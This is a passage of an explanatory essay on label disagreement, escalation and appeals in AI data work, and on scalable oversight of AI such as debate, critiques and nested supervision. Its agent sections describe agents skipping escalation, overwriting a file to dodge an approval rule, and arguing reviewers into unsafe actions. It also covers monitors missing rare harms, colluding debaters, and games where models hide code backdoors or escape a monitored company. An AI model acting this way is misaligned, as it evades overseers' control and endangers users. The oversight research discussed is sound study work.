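The comparisons also have to allow people to disagree. If both replies to the grieving user are secular, nobody can record a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values.

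At least ten people labelled each of the 2,582 sets of answers in the dataset, which is enough to see a large split but not to measure a modest one. If 60% of the public prefers A to B, ten randomly chosen people will split evenly 20% of the time and favour B 17% of the time. A company that can afford only three labels per pair should not infer much from the split on any one pair, though it can still learn from patterns across many similar pairs.

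Choosing a single winner can also make people seem more divided than they are. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more of the answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. This is not strong evidence of hidden agreement, because people accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded answers made sense from a local or cultural point of view. Asking about acceptability also lets people reject every answer, which a forced choice does not allow.

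### When there should be one answer

A company should still correct factual mistakes firmly, ideally with evidence that another person can check. The annotator who confused cents with dollars and the one who missed the security hole made errors; they weren't expressing minority views. If a company kept every label for the sake of pluralism, it would train its models on these errors.

Safety rules also need consistency. Suppose 60% of annotators would let a model answer a dangerous request, and the developer trains the model to answer it 60% of the time. A user who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer. This policy looks like a compromise, but in practice the model would follow the permissive majority.

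The company can better consider different values when it writes the rule. It can consult people who disagree, decide whether the model should answer, and then ask annotators whether each response follows the rule. Annotators no longer have to judge the rule itself, so more of their remaining disagreements will come from mistakes or unclear wording. The company may still have chosen a bad rule, so it should record who objected and why.

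Oesterling and colleagues suggest one way to include minority views. A company could take the rules that predict the majority's safety labels and add rules that distinguish smaller groups, so that the combined model flags anything one of these groups considers harmful. This makes it harder to overlook a group, but the added rules can only make the policy stricter. If eight groups each objected to a different 2% of harmless answers, the combined policy would block 16% of them.

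Whichever procedure a company chooses, it can store the original labels alongside the final decision. A later team could then apply a different rule to the disagreements, or discover that one senior person had settled most of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual preference labels for similar reasons. It also cites an analysis that found the developers of major models almost stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

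### Oversight that ends in a single verdict

Several proposals for supervising capable AI also end with one decision. In debate, for example, the judge has to pick a winner. This suits questions that have a right answer, such as whether the code accepts a file in "/safedir_old". But when two people want different kinds of answer, neither debater has to lie, so honesty no longer gives a debater the advantage that debate is meant to provide. The judge's taste can then decide the winner, and training will reward the debater who appeals to it, much as happened with the senior's choices in the necklace example.

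AI judges already pick clear winners on questions that divide people. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked one to compare answers from MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. They also examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always preferred the model that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five. A debate judge with the same preferences would teach models to sound certain when they should ask a question or present both sides, though these results come from ordinary comparisons rather than debates.

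A judge could instead give a probability, or declare that the answer depends on values and send the question to the people who write the rules. But debaters who were losing on the facts would soon learn to call the dispute a matter of values, and the judge would have to decide whether that was true.

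## Escalation and appeals

A procedure for settling disagreements only helps with items that reach someone who can apply it. Often one annotator labels an item, a reviewer approves it, and nobody records a conflict. Escalation happens before a label is final, while an appeal comes afterward, when a worker believes a reviewer made a mistake.

### What sends an item up

Escalating items when the annotator is unsure takes the least extra work. It uses whatever the annotator noticed while reading, but it misses every mistake made with confidence. For example, an annotator who has never heard of the security hole in the file-opening example would have no reason to escalate it. Escalating items when independent labels disagree catches some confident mistakes, but requires labelling each item twice. A topic rule escalates every item of a certain kind, such as questions about drug doses, whatever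 the annotator thinks. A pipeline can also use a model to score each item and escalate those with low-confidence scores.

The right trigger for escalation depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose a senior review costs $6 and always produces the right label. If a wrong label does $20 of damage, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 30%, and most people would notice a doubt that strong. If the label might approve an answer that helps someone build a weapon, and the company puts the damage at $6,000, the break-even chance is one in a thousand. Annotators can't notice a doubt that small, so a rule that escalates certain topics has to replace their judgement.

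Companies also decide how unsure an annotator must be before passing a task on. Google used to encourage people rating specialised answers from its Gemini model to pass them on if they lacked "critical expertise", according to the Communications Workers of America. In late 2024 it began encouraging raters to judge the parts they understood. A rater who understands the prose of an answer about heart drugs but can't assess the doses would then rate only the prose. Unless the rater can record which part they judged, people using the label can't distinguish it from a cardiologist's.

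### What should come back down

The annotator needs a decision, a reason and sometimes a new line in the guidelines. A bare decision is easy to misread. If the answer to an escalated file-opening pair is just "B", the annotator might conclude that the client likes longer code. One sentence about "/safedir_old" prevents this. A reason also helps when the annotator's first guess was right, because they learn that they can trust their judgement on similar items.

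The speed of replies to escalated questions also matters. Suppose an annotator labels 60 items a day, a tenth of them raise the same question, and the reply takes three days. The annotator will have guessed on 18 more items by then. If the reply changes the guideline, someone has to find those items and similar ones from other annotators, then check them against the new rule.

### The queue and the errors outside it

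Suppose an operation labels 10,000 items a day and annotators escalate 5% of them. At six minutes each, those 500 items take 50 hours of senior reviewers' time, which is more than six people can supply in an eight-hour day. With only five people, the queue grows by 100 items a day. After two working weeks, 1,000 items are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half days.

Finding out what annotators keep asking is usually better than telling them to escalate less. If one unclear line in the guidelines causes 100 of the 500 escalations each day, rewriting that line cuts the queue to 400, which five people can handle.

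A well-run escalation queue can still leave most of the errors in the data. Suppose 600 of a day's 10,000 labels are wrong, and the 500 escalated items include 200 of them. Senior reviewers correct all 200, but the other 400 remain among the 9,500 items that nobody escalated. The system still seems to the reviewers to work well, because 40% of the items they see need correcting, which suggests that annotators are escalating the right ones.

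A random check of 100 of those items would find about four errors and take ten more hours. Without it, nobody would know about the 400 missed errors. One day's check gives only a rough estimate, because it could easily find anywhere from one error to eight. A week of checks covers 500 items and would typically put the daily number of missed errors between about 230 and 570. If most of these errors come from one rule that annotators confidently misread, managers can add a topic rule or a better example.

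### Letting a model choose what people see

Routing by model confidence does not depend on annotators noticing their own mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this kind of routing for preference labels in *RLTHF*.

GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, following a short description of what makes a good answer. A reward model then trains on these labels, and the researchers compare its score for the answer GPT-4o chose with its score for the other one. If the chosen answer scores much higher, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If it scores much lower, the method reverses the label automatically. People label some of the doubtful pairs, starting with those that came closest to being reversed. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels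 that look safest. Then the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the full dataset. On OpenAI's summarisation data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. At 6%, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and five times as much on the summarisation data.

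These gains depended on giving human labels extra weight and filtering out doubtful AI labels, as well as on good routing, because a few hundred corrections have little effect if thousands of uncorrected labels contradict them. In a test starting from a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, the full method gained 9 to 13 points over five rounds. With the human labels but without the extra weight and filtering, it gained about one point.

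However, the "human" labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, and the researchers had altered many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summarisation data. They considered many of these to be annotators' errors, and models trained on the altered labels performed better, though only slightly on the summaries. But the reversals also removed human choices that no reward model could easily predict, including honest differences in taste. They also required all of the human labels, which a company that had paid for only 6% would not have. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can find labels that break a learnable pattern, but much weaker evidence that 6% of real annotators' labels can replace the rest.

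The method can also miss consistent biases in GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and labels that reflect this bias will look safe. To guard against this, people check a small sample of the safest-looking pairs (less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF). This check would expose a labeller that had misunderstood the task, but a bias that made 2% of the sampled labels wrong would produce only about three disagreements, too few to raise suspicion.

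### Reasons to stay silent

Suppose an annotator is 60% sure of a label. If they submit it, they are penalised only if it is wrong and a spot check catches it. With checks on 5% of items, the chance of that is 2%. If they escalate, a senior reviewer will look at the item, and there is a 60% chance that the annotator's first guess was right. If the company penalises these needless escalations, the annotator is 30 times as likely to be penalised for escalating as for guessing. With a $15 deduction for a wrong label, escalating costs the annotator less on average than guessing only if the penalty for a needless escalation is below 50 cents. It is simpler not to penalise escalations, and to talk to annotators who escalate far more often than colleagues doing the same work.

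Under a time limit, asking for help can also cost a worker pay. One teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document for Outlier. The system had flagged two problems, and the teacher fixed one but could not find the other. As time ran out, the teacher risked getting no pay for the task. A worker who could hand over the unfinished document and be paid for the work so far would have no reason to submit a bad guess. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

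Time pressure can also lead annotators to escalate tasks they could have finished themselves. In a survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, more than 60% said they at least occasionally escalated or skipped tasks because the estimated time was too short. A third did so frequently every week. Some of those tasks needed only a few more minutes from the annotator but took up a senior person's time instead. If annotators marked each escalation as "unclear rule", "outside my knowledge" or "not enough time", managers could tell these cases apart.

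The largest risk for a worker is losing access to work. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A worker who doesn't know whether escalations count against them may well decide it is safer not to escalate. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so these problems may be less common in the industry as a whole.

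### Appeals as a check from below

A worker who appeals can tell managers about a reviewer's mistake that nobody else has a reason to report. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. According to the worker, managers often avoided the effort of a proper appeal by saying "it's a numbers game" and advising people to raise their average with more good work. The advice may make sense for the worker's score, since one bad mark among 50 matters little, but it leaves a wrong label in the data and a reviewer who will make the same mistake with other people.

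An appeal also has to be worth the worker's time. In the video-captioning project, where annotators could ask for a regrade, a lost bonus was $5 and good work paid about $14 an hour. A 20-minute appeal would be worthwhile only for someone at least 93% sure of winning. Also paying successful appellants for their time would lower that threshold to about 48%.

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed 776 online platform workers and found that 40% were unaware of any appeal process. It also found evidence that eight of 16 platforms had clear rules for contesting disciplinary decisions and a way to reach a human. Appen, Clickworker, Remotasks, Microworkers, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which all offer data work, were not among the eight. They may still have both, since Fairwork credits a platform only when it finds enough evidence.

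A woman in Peru who worked for Appen told Fairwork that she had tried to contest the loss of her account on a client's platform. The account stopped working in September 2024, the day after she had earned $30, the most she was allowed. An automated email listed possible grounds, such as poor work or working from another country. She said that none applied and that her quality score was between 90% and 95%. Two months later Appen told her that it was investigating, and after four months she had still received no reason. An Outlier worker in the American survey regained access after three months, but only because a manager they had messaged to say goodbye took up the case.

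Companies sometimes withhold reasons deliberately. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI. It tells reviewers to look for patterns that suggest a chatbot wrote the work, but instructs them: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that people could hide their use of AI more easily if they knew what reviewers looked for. The document also forbids AI detection programs because they are unreliable.

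The concern is reasonable, and one dismissed contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI. But a worker who wrote every word themselves cannot answer an accusation without knowing the evidence. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said in a statement that it removes people immediately when it confirms that they used AI, but did not explain how it confirms this or how someone could contest the finding. A company could keep its detection methods secret and still show the evidence to a second reviewer who had no part in the accusation. It could also ask the worker to explain on a call how they reached their answer, which is difficult for someone who pasted in an AI's answer.

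### What an overturn rate can show

Data companies publish little about how often annotators' appeals succeed. The nearest official figures come from social media, where the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderators' decisions to remove posts and suspend accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them.

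Users can also take disputes to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. Because the people who went to the centre were a small, persistent group and a different judge decided their cases, the gap between 30% and 75% does not mean that the platforms wrongly rejected most internal appeals.

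Fees may also matter. Eleven of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies are free for users, and the platform pays the fee regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards bodies for the quantity of cases rather than the quality of decisions. A vendor that paid an outside firm for each appeal an annotator filed could have the same problem.

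The table shows how little one can learn from an overturn rate alone. In every row, reviewers rejected 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them by mistake. In the first three rows, whoever decides the appeals makes no mistakes.

| Conditions | Mistaken rejections appealed | Correct rejections appealed | Overturn rate | Mistakes put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are afraid to appeal | 10 | 2 | 83% | 10 |
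| Appealing takes some effort | 50 | 45 | 53% | 50 |
| Appealing is easy | 80 | 270 | 23% | 80 |
| Appealing is easy, but the judge upholds three-quarters of the mistakes | 80 | 270 | 6% | 20 |

The overturn rate ranges from 6% to 83%, even though the reviewers are equally good throughout. It falls when the process improves because appealing gets easier, but it also falls when the judge becomes careless.

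Complaint outcomes on large platforms show the same ambiguity. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament, Arimont (2026) cites tests by the organisation HateAid in which the share of internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. The platforms might have made fewer mistakes in 2025 or read complaints less carefully, or HateAid might have brought weaker complaints. Meta has also promised Facebook and Instagram users a complaints system that is easy to reach, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If this works, Meta's overturn rate might well fall even if its moderators do not improve.

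If the reversals on appeal are correct, reviewers made at least that many mistakes. Breaking the reversals down by reviewer and by rule also shows managers where to look for problems. To estimate the true error rate, managers have to recheck a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed.

Appeals reveal only wrong rejections, because annotators have no reason to complain when a reviewer approves a bad label. On social media, someone who reported a harmful post can object when the platform leaves it up, but in a data operation, wrong approvals harm the model's future users, who never see the label, so only spot checks can find those mistakes.

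### When an AI agent should call a human

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal, such as fixing software or booking a trip, over too many steps for a person to approve each one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the oversight of agents as a problem of allocating human attention, whereas oversight of ordinary software centres on commands. The triggers for escalation are much the same as for annotators. The agent can ask when it is unsure, a fixed rule can require approval for actions such as payments, and a second model, called a monitor, can flag anything suspicious.

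Agents, like annotators, can have an incentive not to escalate. If users mark an agent down more for needless questions than for bad guesses, which they may not notice, an agent trained on their ratings will learn to guess. An annotator who stays silent is usually just avoiding trouble, but an agent that doesn't ask might be doing something its user would forbid. Developers therefore cannot rely on the agent to report its doubts. Fixed rules about which actions need approval help, but an agent that needs approval to delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one instead.

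Like the escalation queue, monitors can miss problems that reviewers then never see, and these misses are harder to check for. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and people have time to review 500. A good monitor flags 500 actions, including eight of the harmful ones. Reviewers then see about 60 harmless actions for each harmful one, so they can easily slip into approving everything. The other two harmful actions are among the 99,500 that weren't flagged, and a random check of 100 of those has about a 0.2% chance of finding either. Sampling worked for the 400 missed labels because they were common. For rare harms, developers can test the monitor with planted harmful actions, much as managers test reviewers with planted errors.

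A company can correct a wrong label before training, but it may be unable to undo an agent's payment or restore a database the agent deleted, so the agent has to stop and wait for an answer, perhaps overnight. Users who tire of waiting may give it standing permission for all actions of that kind. In a data operation, a senior person who has seen many similar items would normally make such a rule, but with an agent, a single user in a hurry can make it.

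An agent could also appeal to a human reviewer when a monitor blocks a harmless action, and successful appeals would show developers where the monitor is too strict. But a capable agent may argue persuasively for an action that the reviewer should refuse. If training rewards the agent for winning appeals, it will get better at arguing for unsafe actions as well as safe ones.

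## Reviewing work that is beyond the reviewer's ability

In an ordinary reviewer hierarchy, each tier should judge the work better than the tier below. The researcher who settled the file-opening pair, for example, knew about a security hole that the annotator and the reviewer had both missed. But scalable oversight has to work when the system is more capable than the people supervising it.

Corrections lower accuracy when the reviewer is worse at the task than the annotator. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two answers 95% of the time, a reviewer does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 23% of pairs, and the annotator is right in about 83% of those. If the reviewer's choice always stands, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

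The reviewer is still useful, because about 17% of the annotator's labels are wrong where the two disagree, compared with just over 1% where they agree. A weaker reviewer can therefore show where errors are likely, but should not make the final decision on the disputed labels. Most proposals for scalable oversight are ways to settle such disputes without relying on the weaker reviewer's unaided judgment.

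### Specialist tasks and automated review

Data companies already face this problem with specialist work. A manager with no medical training cannot tell whether an answer about heart drugs recommends a safe dose, so the company usually finds a reviewer who can.

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes software that matches workers with projects by background, skills and past work. Someone with a computer science degree might start by evaluating simple code and move on to harder projects as their record improves.

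The same post describes Archie, an automated review system in which AI agents check every annotation against the project's quality rules. Some checks need a single answer from a model, while in others the agents search the web, use tools or debate one another. Human experts set the standards and review edge cases. To tune an agent, the software repeatedly rewrites its instructions and tests them on a set of ideal examples. Before Archie goes into use, Scale AI requires it to match expert human reviewers on pre-delivery checks.

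Requiring an AI reviewer to match the experts' judgments is sensible when the problem is the volume of work. It is less helpful when the work is too hard for the experts, because an AI reviewer that avoided a mistake they all make would match them less well and so look worse.

Scale AI reports that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This figure measures acceptance rather than correctness, and it depends on how strictly the labs check. Under the Safe RLHF rule, the customer samples 50 labels from a batch and accepts the batch if they disagree with at most five. A batch would pass this check 97% of the time even if the customer would dispute almost one in twenty of its labels. A customer who cannot judge the work may accept even more of it.

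An AI reviewer also has to identify when to call a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a second Scale AI publication, tested AI agents on questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence, and a rule decided which answers to send to a clinician. Without help, two of the 16 systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To meet a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance. The arrangement still relies on clinicians who can recognise the right answer.

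### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI reviewers with human experts on difficult work. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals and split the reviews of each paper into separate criticisms. Some reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and others from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any code. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields, judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

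Rating individual criticisms avoids relying on the reviewers' overall verdicts, which are a poor standard. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on all three qualities combined, and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. In one case, an agent noticed that a paper's code passed data to a standard equation solver without checking for a condition that makes the solver fail. It quoted the code and the solver's documentation, and reported reproducing the failure.

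The study's design probably favoured the models a little. The researchers told the models to make at most five criticisms, and the models supported each one with quotations. Human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms and could include small suggestions, which lower the average rating. The score measures the quality of a typical criticism, so a reviewer could score well while missing serious faults. However, the three models date from late 2025, and later ones may be better.

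The AI reviewers also had weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms arose because they knew too little about a subfield's accepted methods, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones instead of replacing them, which seems right for these models.

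### Judging research that nobody has done yet

A reviewer can check a finished paper's data and code, but a research proposal offers much less to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced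 researcher would match the label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as 41%, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

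One reason for the poor results is that the models gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer, even though they were instructed not to focus on it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' written reasons suggested that the question drove their choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

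The labels also have weaknesses. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that both people and models had too little information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels record what experienced people expected to be useful.

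Because of this, such a test can detect a bad judge but cannot identify one that is better than the people who wrote the labels. If each pair has a right answer and the researchers err independently and equally often, 77% agreement means that each label is right about 87% of the time. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score only about 87%, and some models that had merely learned these researchers' tastes would score the same.

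Models do much better at research when experiments can settle who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results, and the model used them to plan the next round. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it. The human standard took an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

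The two tests are compatible because they cover different skills and mostly different models. Together, they suggest a problem for a company that wants AI to review AI research. Its models may already design experiments better than its experts, while other models are still no better than chance at choosing between written proposals.

### What decomposition, debate and critiques add

Researchers can score a trial of scalable oversight only if somebody can answer its questions. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for a non-expert. The expert supplies the answers, and researchers measure how much an oversight method helps the non-expert. Researchers can also use studies completed too recently to appear in the model's training data.

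Decomposition, the idea behind iterated amplification, gives reviewers smaller things to judge. Data operations already use it when they replace an overall mark with a rubric of yes-or-no questions, and the video project uses it to divide a description into five captions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) was an early trial. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book, so reviewers did not have to read the book to judge the pieces. About 5% of the finished summaries were as good as human ones.

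However, the small judgements have to combine into a correct large one. If a question is split into 20 parts and reviewers judge each part correctly 95% of the time, they will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. Some parts may also be nearly as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a new model. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether this is true of safety research.

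Debate adds a participant who has a reason to find faults in the work. Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In the confirmation bias study, reading arguments for both answers made no significant difference overall, but that study included no rebuttals.

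*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested debates with AI judges of many strengths. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This may be because both debaters became more persuasive together. The results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

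This pattern is good for supervision because improving the judge helps and improving the debaters does little harm. It depends on both debaters really trying to win. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might collude to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true.

A critique can make a hidden fault easy to check. A reviewer who has never heard of the security hole in the file-opening example will not find it by rereading the code, but if a critique mentions "/safedir_old", the reviewer can try that path in a few seconds. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones on 63% of code samples with naturally occurring errors. Contractors who worked with the AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

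The study of scientific papers shows that AI reviewers can now raise valid objections that specialists missed, but they still make enough mistakes that someone has to check each objection. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the work can do this when the critique suggests a test, as in the file-opening example. But if the objection is that a proposal rests on the wrong theory, the reviewer may be no better at judging the objection than at judging the proposal.

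### Partial knowledge from several specialists

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but several specialists each know part of the answer. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. In most pipelines, the manager treats "not my field" only as a reason to find somebody else. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers to measure an AI model's accuracy.

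Suppose 400 medical cases each have four possible answers: a disease of the heart, the lungs, the kidneys or the nerves. Each case goes to one of four specialists, chosen at random, who says whether the disease is in their field. About 100 cases will reach the right specialist, who says yes, which gives the full answer. In the rest, the specialist says no, which rules out one wrong answer.

The researchers then count in how many of those 300 cases the AI gave the answer that the specialist ruled out. This never happens when the AI is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and because the specialist was chosen at random, there is a one-in-three chance that this is the answer they ruled out. If the AI gave the ruled-out answer in 30 of the 300 cases, it was therefore probably wrong in about 90, so its accuracy is about 70%.

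In general, if there are $K$ possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out answer in a share $q$ of cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A}=(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

Here $q$ is 0.9 and $K$ is 4, which gives $3\times0.9-2=0.7$.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer. With 300 "no" answers, the estimate of 70% has a margin of about ten points either way, while 300 full answers would give a margin of about five. To get the same precision from "no" answers alone, the researchers need $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many, where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $A$ is the AI's accuracy. This is nearly four times as many in this example, and would be 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and an AI that is right 20% of the time. Combining both kinds of answer is better, with more weight given to the more precise estimate. The 100 "yes" answers and 300 "no" answers together give a margin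 of about seven points.

The estimate is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Because the formula multiplies $q$ by $K-1$, an error of two percentage points in $q$ becomes an error of six points in the estimated accuracy with four possible answers, and 30 points with 16. Specialists also have to cover their whole field, including conditions they seldom see.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, financial reports and medical abstracts. The combined estimates were usually close to the accuracy measured with the full answer key, but estimates from "no" answers alone were unreliable when there were many options and little data. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate's standard deviation was about 16 points. It fell to about six on a larger set. They also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents,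 and the chosen designs did better than handwritten ones on all three sets of questions tested.

No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the known correct ones, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real experts are wrong about the limits of their own field. The method also gives only an average. A manager learns that about 30% of the AI's answers are wrong, but usually not which ones, and has to find some other way to correct them. The question also needs a fixed list of possible answers, divided between people who can each judge one. That suits a search for the faulty component in a large piece of software, where each team can say whether the bug is in its part, but it is much harder to see how it would suit a choice between two research proposals.

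### Supervising in small steps

A company might avoid a large gap in ability between supervisor and model by moving up in small steps. A trusted model supervises one that is slightly more capable. If that goes well, the second model becomes the trusted supervisor of a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and try to estimate how often it would succeed.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests language models in four games in which a supervisor, called the Guard, tries to beat an opponent called the Houdini. In Debate, the judge is the Guard. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

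The researchers gave the models ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model also has a general rating, based on votes by people comparing models' answers. In the theory, a model's rating in each game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, rises steadily with its general rating, and levels off once it plays as well as the game allows. The ratings for the two roles can start at different levels and rise at different rates. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved much faster than the Guards, but mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, and these were no harder to spot than the working backdoors of weaker models.

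With several steps, every supervisor has to win, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies the theory to an AI whose general rating is 800 points above the first supervisor's. It assumes a simple case where both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. In the last column, supervisors are rated 400 points higher in the game than equally capable opponents.

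| Number of steps | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if the game favours supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

When the game favours neither side, adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. Smaller steps improve the supervisor's chance at each step, but that chance never reaches 50%, and more wins are needed. When the game favours supervisors, four steps are much better than one, because each supervisor wins about 76% of the time. Beyond four steps, the gain at each step is too small to make up for the extra chance of failure. More steps therefore help when the total gap is large and a supervisor usually beats an opponent of its own general ability.

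Later steps become easier if Guards improve faster than Houdinis, as in the debate game, and harder if they improve more slowly. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight methods that favour the supervisor from the start and in which improvements in the supervisor make more difference than improvements in the opponent.

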